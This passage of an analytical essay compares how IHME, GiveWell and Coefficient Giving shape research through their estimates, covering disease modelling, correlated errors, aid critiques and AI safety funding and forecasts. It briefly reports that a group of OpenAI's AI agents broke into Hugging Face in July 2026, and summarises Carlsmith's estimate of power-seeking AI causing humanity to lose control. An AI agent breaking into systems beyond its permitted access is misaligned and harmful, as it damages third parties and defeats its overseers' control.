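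The USAID cuts of 2025 suggest a more ordinary threat to national data, which is an interruption in funding. According to Molenaar, Kenya's health information system went offline for a time because the cuts had disrupted payment of a routine service fee. The cuts mostly haven't pushed countries to take over their own data systems, although some people hoped they would.

Another version of the argument concerns how donors spend their money. The Gates Foundation's current grant gives IHME a little over $50 million a year. Divided among 50 poor countries, that would be about $1 million each. This could improve a lot of record-keeping but would probably fall far short of registering every death in a country the size of Nigeria. The foundation would also lose its global comparisons for those years. Abdi and colleagues still think the primary investment should move from international modelling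 to national systems, and over a few decades they may be right, since good records would improve the models too.

### Whose problems count

Abdi and colleagues, who include researchers in Mogadishu, also make the moral argument that the present system is a form of epistemic injustice, which means wronging people by shutting out what they know. They argue that institutions in rich countries choose which diseases to model, which data to trust and how to value disability. Donors then tie money to the resulting indicators, so a ministry has to pursue what outsiders count, even if it thinks its people need something else. Abdi and colleagues call this a "metric-driven governance trap".

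The best example Abdi and colleagues give is performance-based financing, in which a donor pays when a health programme meets numerical targets. More than 30 countries in sub-Saharan Africa have such schemes. A country at war is likely to have both the greatest need and the worst records, so it struggles to produce the numbers and then loses the money. They also write that ministers' briefings now routinely start with foreign estimates that the ministers' own statisticians privately doubt. They cite no source for this, but it matches what officials told Pisani and Kok.

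Some of the critics' evidence is weaker than it looks. They credit burden estimates with drawing attention to mental illness, then list mental health among the conditions that DALYs fail to capture. They also cite a Nigerian study of maternal health records in which two reporting systems agreed barely more often than by chance (a kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). That is a good reason to distrust a model built on such records, but it is an equally good reason to distrust the national system the critics would like to rely on instead. Much of the harm they describe also comes from donors' payment rules, such as paying clinics by the number of children they vaccinate, which donors could still do without IHME.

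Their point about disability weights is stronger, because better surveys of deaths could not answer it. A household survey in Cape Town produced weights significantly different from IHME's. If people in two places disagree about how bad it is to be blind, a single global weight must depart from the judgment of at least one group.

Local knowledge has limits too. Tichenor and Sridhar describe how health workers at a hospital in Malawi reacted to international estimates of maternal deaths. One couldn't believe the figure was so low when there was so much public mourning. Hospitals see the most dangerous births, so their staff tend to overestimate the national rate. But the staff might also have known about deaths that the model missed, and they had no practical way to find out which explanation was right.

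### Has IHME become a monopoly?

According to The Nation, Gates said he wanted IHME to become "the definitive source of information", and several scholars told the magazine that IHME had become a monopoly. IHME replied that alternatives exist for nearly everything it publishes. Its past dealings with other large institutions offer evidence on whether it has a monopoly.

WHO and IHME signed their first agreement in May 2015. It was meant to make health estimates more open and consistent, according to NextBillion's *A Commitment to Improve Global Health Information* (2015), and to make data easier to exchange, according to Mathers. But IHME continued to withhold most of its input data.

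The second agreement, in May 2018, went much further. WHO (2018) announced that it would "make full use" of the GBD and publish summaries of its estimates in policy documents where appropriate. WHO and IHME promised to share data and methods, and planned to produce a single GBD together. IHME (2018) reported that both leaders were committed to releasing all results and the code behind them. Tichenor and Sridhar warned that year that the world would depend on one partnership for its health data, and that the Gates Foundation had ensured that "only these data will be accepted globally".

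That didn't happen. On 2 October 2026, more than eight years after signing, WHO released a new edition of its own Global Health Estimates (WHO, 2026). The estimates cover more than 160 diseases and injuries from 2000 to 2023 (Anderson, 2026, *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death*). Mathers had predicted that WHO would eventually want to expand its own statistical work again, and WHO had never entirely given that work up.

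The World Bank also turned IHME down. Its president, Jim Kim, announced in 2017 that the Bank would work with IHME on a Human Capital Index, a ranking of countries by the health and education of their people. The Bank's staff looked at IHME's data first, found that many estimates rested on very few measurements, and built their own index. One of them gave three reasons at a public talk in July 2018, which Tichenor and Sridhar attended or had notes from:

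- Staff wouldn't be able to tell a minister which study a figure came from.
- They would lose an opening to argue for better data collection, because the gaps would no longer be visible.
- They couldn't easily track progress, because an estimate might change when IHME changed its methods.

WHO shares the third problem with IHME. It warns that its estimates for 2021 aren't comparable with its earlier ones, and in 2026 it changed COVID-19's rank among causes of death in 2021 from second to first.

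WHO wanted to replace its index of universal health coverage, which tracks whether people can get the care they need, with one from IHME. In 2018, the experts who oversee indicators for the UN's development goals refused. According to Mathers, they thought the IHME index relied too much on complex modelling and was too far removed from countries' own data for member states to accept. A critic of IHME would see the refusal as a healthy check, while Murray could fairly see it as an example of his 2004 complaint that governments' feelings affect how anyone measures them.

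IHME isn't strictly a monopoly, because large institutions can refuse its numbers and have done so. They could because they had their own statisticians, money and mandate. A small charity, or a ministry with two analysts, has much less choice. Even where IHME has rivals, the choice can be narrower than it appears. For countries without usable death records, WHO bases its estimates for many causes on IHME's analyses, according to its notes on method. WHO's *Global Health Estimates* page lists the GBD among its sources.

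Real competition between estimates can help decision-makers. IHME's independent advisory committee commissioned a review of the institute's tuberculosis figures, and *Improving the quality of the Global Burden of Disease tuberculosis estimates* calls decision-makers fortunate to have two sets of estimates. Differences between the two can confuse people, but they can also signal genuine uncertainty that a single set would hide.

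### Circular research

The bed-net study that Bendavid co-wrote shows how a shared source can make an assumption look like evidence. Suppose two districts have no death records, and a model assumes that each would have 100 malaria deaths without nets and that deaths fall by 5% for every ten percentage points of net coverage. The model then estimates 90 deaths in District A, which has 20% coverage, and 60 in District B, which has 80%.

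A researcher who downloads these figures will find that the district with more nets had a third fewer deaths. That difference comes from the model's assumption that nets reduce deaths, so it isn't evidence that they do. The figures would be the same even if every net in District B were still in its box.

IHME's real models use many other inputs, and death records make the estimates more accurate where they exist. The circularity is therefore worst where data are scarcest, which is also where researchers are most tempted to use IHME's figures. IHME told The Nation that it doesn't police how others use its figures. Bendavid thought users should be very cautious about what they infer from them.

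This also shows how a funder's conflict of interest could distort the evidence even if everyone involved is honest. A donor pays for nets, coverage rises, the model lowers its estimate of deaths, and the donor reports that the programme is saving lives. The Gates Foundation funded both the estimates in Bendavid's study and the Global Fund, whose work the study evaluated.

GiveWell avoids this circular reasoning because it takes the effect of nets from randomised trials and uses IHME's estimates only for the number of deaths there are to prevent.

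### Why agreement can be worth so little

People often treat agreement between several estimates as confirmation. How much it is worth depends on whether the estimates share their errors. Suppose there are n estimates of the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, r would be 0 and this would fall to σ²/n. Averaging n correlated estimates is therefore as good as averaging this many independent ones:

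effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty estimates with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9, independent estimates. Adding more barely helps, since even a million would be equivalent to no more than 2. If 20 charities all copied the same GBD table, r is 1 and their figures count as a single estimate.

The same formula applies when GiveWell averages IHME's figures with the UN's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the two are worth only about 1.1 independent estimates. Suppose GiveWell then adds a new household survey that neither group has used and that is about as accurate as the other two sources. An equally weighted average of all three is worth nearly 2 independent estimates, so adding the survey helps much more than adding the UN's figures to IHME's did.

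Nobody seems to have measured r, the correlation between IHME's and WHO's errors, and it probably varies a lot by disease. Their old dispute about adult malaria suggests that they weren't making all the same mistakes. For depression the correlation must be much higher, because WHO takes most of its disability estimates from IHME. Anderson reports that the rate of healthy life lost to depressive disorders rose by about 20% between 2019 and 2023 in WHO's new figures. If IHME reports a similar rise, that will add little evidence that the rise is real.

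Only the correlation between two groups' errors reduces the value of a second opinion, so the formula should be applied to the errors, not to the estimates themselves. Two careful groups' estimates will be highly correlated across countries because both are roughly right. For example, both will conclude that malaria kills more people in Nigeria than in Japan.

### The political case against GiveWell

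GiveWell's critics, mostly economists and philosophers, have worried more about what it leaves out than about the death rates it uses. Several responded to an essay by the philosopher Peter Singer in a 2015 Boston Review forum on effective altruism.

Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics later that year, argued that in the worst-governed countries, bad politics does more than a lack of foreign money to keep people poor. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and consent has some reason to serve them. Foreign funding for services weakens that reason, so aid can save lives and still help to keep a bad government in power. Deaton accused Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, of using better health care for mothers and children to win foreign support for an oppressive regime. A trial of that health care would measure the lives saved but not the political effects.

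Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, replied in a blog post that year, *The Lack of Controversy Over Well-Targeted Aid*. He observed that the best-known critics of aid mostly object to large transfers to governments, and that many of them, including Deaton, accept that some health programmes have done a great deal of good. This was a good answer in 2015, but it is less complete now because GiveWell's 2026 grant for nets in the DRC is larger than everything it directed to charities in 2015. The amount presumably matters if foreign money affects how a government treats its citizens.

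Daron Acemoglu, another economist in the forum, worried that when outsiders take over services people expect from a government, it may become harder for the state to build its own capacity and its citizens' trust. He also doubted that anyone could measure the value of a dollar given to a cause such as a human rights group. A donor who insists on measurement will then tend to favour whatever is easy to measure.

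GiveWell's defenders can point out that many of its grantees work with the state. New Incentives pays parents to bring babies to mostly government-run clinics, which gives people more reason to use public services. The philosopher Brian Berkey argues in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018) that effective altruism has no objection in principle to political reform and should support it wherever it would do more good. Coefficient Giving already funds policy work. But this doesn't fully answer Acemoglu, since somebody still has to estimate how much good a reform would do, and GiveWell's method works best for programmes that have been tested in trials.

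*Effective Altruism's Political Blind Spot* (2015), by the political scientist Emily Clough, describes in more detail how a trial could miss the damage. Suppose 100 families use a bad government clinic, and a charity opens a better one nearby. The 30 families most able to complain move to the charity's clinic. Officials then face less pressure, and the government clinic gets worse for the 70 who stay.

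Made-up numbers show how large the error could be. If each of the 30 families gains 10 points of health and each of the 70 loses 3, the net gain is 300 − 210, or 90 points. A study that compares the two groups would find a difference of 13 points per family, which suggests a gain of 390 points across the 30 families. That is more than four times the true figure, because the calculation adds the comparison group's losses to the benefit when it should subtract them.

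This is a serious problem for a charity that runs its own schools or clinics. It applies much less to nets and seasonal malaria drugs, which rarely give anyone a reason to abandon a public service. GiveWell's 15% deduction in its Nigerian estimate covers money that other funders withdraw, but Clough and Acemoglu worry about lost pressure and trust, which the model does not include.

In *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, a 2024 Wired article, the philosopher Leif Wenar argued that aid, like medicine, can have side effects. He accused GiveWell of advertising the lives its charities save without telling donors enough about the people those charities might harm. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *Anti-Philanthropic Misdirection* that a list of possible harms means little unless someone weighs them against the benefits. On this view, if bed nets prevent thousands of deaths, a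 few cases of misuse are no reason to stop giving.

Chappell is right about the decision to give, and GiveWell's reviews do consider possible harms. But adding up benefits and harms doesn't settle every question about harm. A drug company has to warn patients about side effects even when the drug is clearly worth taking, because patients take the risk. GiveWell writes mainly for donors, who don't take on the risks of the programs they fund.

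### What an open spreadsheet can't settle

GiveWell is far more open than the Gates Foundation, and more open than IHME. Anyone can download its model, change the value it assigns to a child's life or the cost of a net, and see how the results change. This largely answers the complaint about secrecy, but GiveWell has a harder time passing Shiffman and Shawar's other two tests.

GiveWell decided not to renew a mosquito net campaign in Anambra. A parent there could read the reasoning, find a mistake and write to GiveWell, which might well listen, but the parent couldn't appeal the decision or vote out the people who made it. If GiveWell was wrong, the parent would go without a net, while GiveWell's staff would add the mistake to their records.

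GiveWell's defenders reasonably answer that the money belongs to donors, who have to choose somehow, and that nobody in Anambra or anywhere else has a right to it. They add that any donor who picks one programme over another exercises the same power, usually with less thought and no published reasons. Donors can also leave if they stop trusting GiveWell, which gives them real control that the people the programmes serve don't have.

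That answer is convincing for a small charity evaluator, but less so for one whose threshold now guides how money is allocated at the Global Fund. Governments there can at least choose which programmes to request, but they can't change the threshold or the moral weights behind it.

GiveWell could share some of its analytic authority without giving up cost-effectiveness. It took a step toward this in 2019, when it paid for a survey of moral weights in Ghana and Kenya. It had sensible technical reasons for not using the answers directly, but the respondents had no say in what GiveWell did with them.

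## AI safety funding and the funder's published analyses

Coefficient Giving is also the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which it has supported since 2015. Its staff have written several well-known forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and it pays outside organisations to measure AI progress. There is much less evidence than in global health about how this work has affected grantees, and a lot of it comes from the funder.

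### Who pays for AI safety work

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, estimates what eleven funders gave in 2025 and what most of them will give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
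| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 19 | 10 (two give no figure) |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

Dividing Coefficient's figure by the total gives a rough share of 72% in 2025 and 56% in 2026. Coefficient's 2025 figure includes only public grants from two of its funds. Still, it fits with Moore's (2026) estimate in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that about half of the roughly $1 billion Coefficient moved that year went to global catastrophic risks, a category that also includes pandemics. Some money is counted twice because Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller grantmakers.

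The expected fall in Coefficient's share depends on other funders' growth. The bulletin's figure for Longview is double what Longview moved in the first half of 2026, and its figure for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on $130 million of grants so far. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share would be 65%. Coefficient's own total could also change. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 (Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026)). But its grantmakers expect to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures alone, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

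These shares leave out government AI safety institutes, the safety teams inside AI companies, and companies' support for outside research, such as the grants of up to $50,000 in computing credits in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). So 72% is a share of philanthropic grants, not of all AI safety spending. This other spending affects how dependent people are on Coefficient. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. A researcher with that option has less to fear from losing a grant, though a nonprofit's director may have no other source for the organisation's budget.

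### Donors with AI shares

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, went public in November 2026. It has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion, which Berger rounds to about $40 billion in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. If only 5% of the $37 billion went to AI safety and the rest to other causes, the field would receive $1.85 billion a year, slightly more than all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. 80,000 Hours guesses in *Grantmaking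 for AI safety* that philanthropic funding for the field up to mid-2026 totaled less than $5 billion.

Nobody knows how much of this money will arrive, or when. The money may not reduce Coefficient's influence, since some of the new donors may give through Coefficient. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger said that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it had basically no idea how much these donors would bring.

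### Forecasts by the funder's staff

From 2019 a team at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, investigated the beliefs behind its priorities, especially about AI. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls an early summary of the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Its staff published at least one long quantitative report on each:

- Soon: Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Cotra combined this with forecasts of computing prices and developers' budgets, and put even odds on such an AI by about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the date to about 2040.
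- Fast: Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds modelled how quickly AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. Davidson's median was about three years.
- Big: In 2021 Davidson asked whether AI could raise world economic growth to 30% a year, roughly ten times its recent rate, and judged that this could plausibly happen this century.
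- Bad: Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI estimated the chance that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

Carlsmith's calculation is a little like one of GiveWell's. It multiplies the probabilities of six steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The first two steps are that by 2070 it becomes feasible to build AI that can plan and act in the world at a high level (65%), and that people have strong incentives to build it (80%). The third is that making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that is still attractive to use (40%). In the last three, some of these systems seek power in damaging ways (65%), their power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control (40%), and the result is an existential catastrophe (95%).

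0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's estimate is about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Changing only the two 40% inputs to 60% would raise the original 5% to about 12%. Every input is Carlsmith's judgement, so a sceptical grantee could dispute the numbers but not check them against a survey.

These reports did not quickly persuade everyone inside the organisation. Berger, who worked mainly on global health, at first doubted that the AI work was as important or as tractable as colleagues thought. In the March letter, Berger attributes a later change of mind to years of AI progress that did not slow down, and concedes that people who expected powerful AI soon had made better predictions.

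Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all left Coefficient in 2025, Carlsmith to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. Berger wrote that other organisations could now do this kind of research, but that Coefficient increasingly needed people who could turn it into a grantmaking strategy. Coefficient's in-house forecasting has therefore shrunk while its AI budget has grown. Unlike GiveWell's models, the reports never estimated how much good a particular grant would do. Moore lists Founders Pledge as the only charity evaluator that covers AI risk.

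### Measurements and forecasts from grantees

Coefficient also pays for much of the data that people in AI safety use to follow AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022, tracks the computing power behind AI models and combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) names it as a grantee and notes that the UK government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited its work. Other grantees include Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which compiles data on AI investment and computer chips, and the makers of Cybench and LAB-Bench, which developers use to test new models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology.

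Evaluations and benchmarks may have been the largest part of Coefficient Giving's technical safety programme in 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an entry in a database that uses a language model to check its claims, puts them at 68% of $28 million in recorded technical grants. The record is incomplete, since Coefficient reports a total of $46 million for that year.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which has received Open Philanthropy money since its launch in 2022, runs surveys and tournaments on questions such as the risk of human extinction. In its best-known result, from a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Carlsmith's 5% isn't strictly comparable, because it covered a shorter period and a wider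 range of catastrophes, but the superforecasters were clearly much less worried than Open Philanthropy's staff. That is an awkward result for Open Philanthropy, which suggests that it doesn't dictate its grantees' findings.

Tournament participants also spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuasive ones, but the experts and superforecasters ended up about as far apart on AI as they had begun. This makes it less likely that a long report alone could convince many sceptics. Follow-up work by the institute, cited in Berger's letter, found that AI had reached benchmarks much faster than most participants in either group expected, and that the experts had been less wrong than the superforecasters.

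These measurements seem to have influenced the funder at least as much as the funder's forecasts have influenced others. Berger relied on Epoch's index, the institute's comparison and the evaluation group METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete. Coefficient has since assigned a senior staff member to build a team for the possibility that powerful AI arrives soon.

### How grantmakers steer research

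Coefficient's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The increase followed a public request for proposals that described the research Coefficient wanted. Staffing had also held down the earlier total. In January 2025, 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* noted that Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical nonprofits, partly because it had struggled to hire grantmakers. Some of the new money therefore probably paid for work that researchers already wanted to do, rather than work they took up to fit the funder's agenda.

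Coefficient's grantmakers are open about trying to influence what people propose. One writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that most of the job is getting better proposals, by describing desired projects, pitching research agendas to promising researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes writing memos that shape how the wider field thinks about strategy and bringing grantees together to discuss questions such as the top AI policy priorities for 2026. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient lists unsolved problems that it thinks nobody has taken responsibility for and looks for founders to work on them.

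A memo could persuade a researcher with no grant at stake on its arguments alone, but a pitch from someone who can pay for the work is also an offer of money. Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, which covers all its causes, says that when its staff mention that an activity might be worthwhile, grantees sometimes return with a major proposal to do it or change their plans, even when they have good reasons to think the idea is bad. Funders can therefore put pressure on grantees without threatening them. The document suggests that staff say explicitly that they are only thinking aloud and would defer to the grantee, which probably helps a confident grantee more than a nervous one.

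Open Philanthropy had a similar worry in 2023, when it gave prizes for outside essays on AI timelines and risk. The judges liked some entries whose conclusions they rejected. Open Philanthropy also asked researchers not to treat the winning essays as a guide to the best topics, which suggests it expected some to do so.

Training affects the field before anyone applies for a grant. In 2019 Open Philanthropy first granted $250,000 to the programme that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains cohorts of about 100 several times a year and reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Coefficient also supports BlueDot's online courses, which more than 4,500 people had taken by October 2025. People who apply to an AI safety programme mostly worry about AI already, so selection must explain part of the agreement between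 the funder and the people it pays, though courses can also persuade people.

Several kinds of evidence available in global health are missing for AI safety. Nobody seems to have compared what AI safety organisations worked on before and after a staff forecast changed. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because Cotra moved her forecast to about 2040 only months before ChatGPT appeared, which could also have changed what organisations worked on. Open Philanthropy has surveyed its grantees anonymously, but there appear to be no published results on whether those in AI safety changed their priorities to get money. AI safety also has no equivalent of the outside evaluation of IHME that the Gates Foundation helped to commission.

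### Public disagreement and its possible cost

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a November 2024 forum post that grantees freely disagree with the funder (lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes*). He called disagreement "fine and normal" and said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe, and that grantees sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies. If that is accurate, Open Philanthropy can't have been selecting only for agreement. But a funder can tolerate a lot of dissent and still not hear most of it, and Open Philanthropy acknowledges in its guidance on grantees, "By default, we do not get much pushback."

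Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied to Muehlhauser that he thought Open Philanthropy's staff were happy to work with their critics, but that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through. In an interview summarised in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he also claimed that projects had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The interviewers pointed out that Habryka's account is one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent them a written response.

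In 2026 Habryka announced a new fund, Lightcone Commons, and the bulletin lists Moskovitz among its first donors. This is some evidence against the fear of retaliation, since Habryka's earlier public criticism evidently didn't end their relationship for good. But few people in the field are as well known as Habryka, and a less prominent critic might still be cautious.

Their exchange also confirmed that the donors' preferences limit what the staff can fund. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Good Ventures also declined to fund research on whether digital minds could matter morally, although Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it. A forecast of AI timelines wouldn't explain either decision. Longview now runs a Digital Minds Fund and Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare, so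 researchers on that subject can apply elsewhere.

### The case for more donors

Coefficient says it wants less of the field to depend on it. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, it describes Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and hopes that other funders will correct the two organizations' blind spots. For example, it says that Open Philanthropy was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive, and that the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting some of that research while Open Philanthropy caught up.

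Many of Coefficient's top grantees want Good Ventures or any other single source to provide only a minority of their money. This can give outside donors unusual leverage. If a grantee will accept at most half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else allows it to accept one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient's appeal to outside donors also states that the opportunities it recommends to them are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The appeal gives reasons for this figure, another funder-produced number, but no calculation that a donor could check.

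Coefficient has become somewhat less dependent on Good Ventures. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors across all causes, more than twice as much as in 2024, so Good Ventures supplied roughly 80% of the total, down from at least about 85% the year before. Habryka estimated 95% for 2024, but that estimate left out grants that other donors would have made anyway.

More donors don't necessarily mean more independent opinions. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes a private donor who chooses AI safety grants from recommendations that Coefficient's staff have already vetted. That donor can refuse a grant but won't see the applicants that staff rejected. Muehlhauser would reply that outside donors turn down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so they are clearly using their own judgement. Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) provide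 a stronger check because they find and assess projects themselves. According to a separate count, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, SFF recommended 89 organisations in 2025 and gave about $34 million to AI.

### Shares in AI companies

In October 2026, Coefficient pledged to give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares it receives from then on by investing in AI and biosecurity companies. Coefficient makes these investments because some important safety work happens at for-profit companies. By default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds this way, which should help keep its AI policy work "credibly independent". The pledge does not cover shares that Good Ventures or Moskovitz already own.

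Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) all invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences with Wendy Schmidt. The four funders connected to these investors provided about 86% of the 2025 total in the table. A grantee that adds donors from this group becomes less dependent on any one of them, but its dependence on Anthropic's fortunes falls much less.

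The size of Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic is hard to establish. Bass (2026), a hostile critic writing on social media, alleges that Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into the foundation, and that they rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now make up most of its portfolio. One scenario in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is an 80% fall in Anthropic's value. If Bass's figures are roughly right, that would cost Good Ventures about $6 billion, three times what Coefficient expects to give to all its causes in 2026.

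Bass argues that the funder's stake in Anthropic gives AI safety groups a reason to exaggerate the danger, because fear makes Anthropic's models look impressive and could lead to regulation that helps the company. But a shareholder could just as easily want its grantees to keep quiet, since strict rules might hurt the company. As with the Gates Foundation and malaria deaths, the funder could be accused of bias in either case. Muehlhauser writes that several grantees regularly criticise the leading AI companies and that some propose rules that nearly all of those companies seem to oppose. This is some evidence that the funder's stake hasn't silenced them, but it could still subtly affect which critics get funded.

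This conflict has already arisen. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' own valuations. In this case Redwood also relied on Coefficient, whose main donor had invested in OpenAI's rival. An investigator without such ties might have been hard to find; Berger told Smith that safety organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

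## Which parts of the comparison hold for AI safety

Coefficient's AI safety analyses differ from both IHME's and GiveWell's in what they estimate and in how anyone could check them.

| | IHME | GiveWell | Coefficient's AI safety analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the estimates | Death and ill health by cause and place | Good done per dollar by a programme | When powerful AI will arrive, and the chance that it causes a catastrophe |
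| How soon events can correct them | Weeks for a pandemic forecast, years where surveys are rare | Years, when a trial or survey reports; never for moral weights | Months or years for AI progress; perhaps never in time for a catastrophe |
| Rivals with their own data | Some: UN bodies, which share many of IHME's sources | Few: critics mostly rework GiveWell's inputs | Some: many forecasters, who share a few measurements |
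| Whether outsiders can rerun the work | Seldom, because IHME withholds most input data | Yes, in a spreadsheet | Yes, but the catastrophe estimate rests on judgement |
| Who controls publication | IHME and journals, with Gates Foundation oversight of some press releases | GiveWell | The funder for staff reports, grantees for most measurements |
| Whether a number decides funding by rule | No | Largely: a programme must normally reach 6x | No public rule |
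| Other income for a grantee | IHME, itself the grantee, gets about 40% elsewhere | Ranges from a small part of the budget to most of it | Other funders gave roughly 28% of the field's grants in 2025 |

### Selection of like-minded grantees

Selection is probably stronger in AI safety than in global health. A nurse can join a bed-net charity without an opinion on cost-effectiveness, but few people leave a software job to work on AI risk unless they already think the risk is serious. Coefficient Giving also helps to start organisations, so it sometimes chooses the leader before there is a grantee to influence. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

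It is less clear that the funder's forecasts guided its choices. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls Open Philanthropy staff saying that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the funder's view, and that MIRI should address their premises if it wanted money. Another participant in the discussion replied that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work on scenarios where AI arrives earlier and is more dangerous than in the reports' central estimates, because staff thought they could make more difference there. If that is right, an applicant who expected powerful AI by 2030 had little reason to hide that view.

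Reputation may also have mattered. A third participant cited the funder's write-up of an early grant to MIRI, which reportedly said that staff could have justified up to $1.5 million but chose $0.5 million because of the signal a larger sum would send.

### Reluctance to criticise a main funder

Grantees' reluctance to criticise funders should carry over too, since it depends on who pays and hardly at all on the subject. Open Philanthropy told its staff that potential grantees often fear that critical feedback could cost them funding. Being able to get a job at an AI company offers little protection to the head of an organisation, who would have to abandon the staff to take it.

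New donors may help less than one would expect from their number. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but depend on very few advisers to find and vet projects. A critic who fell out with one adviser could lose access to several donors.

Some grantees do raise concerns publicly. In the post *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* (2026), the chief executive of Fortify Health, a flour-fortification charity that GiveWell has funded, warned that concentrated funding could let one methodological error spread through the whole system. The chief executive also worried that pressure to spend quickly would displace slow checks, such as the blood tests that can take a year to show whether fortified flour reduces anaemia, and told readers to discount the post's optimism because the charity stood to benefit. However,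 the post began by praising the grant and did not dispute any estimate on which Fortify Health's own funding depends.

Open Philanthropy's staff sometimes withheld their opinions so that grantees wouldn't fit their work to them. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a grantee, recalled in the discussion with Yudkowsky that one staff member had refused to share an opinion for this reason, which the researcher found frustrating. Grantees who don't know a funder's opinions are less able to imitate them, but they are also less able to correct the ones that are wrong.

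### Agreement that comes from shared data

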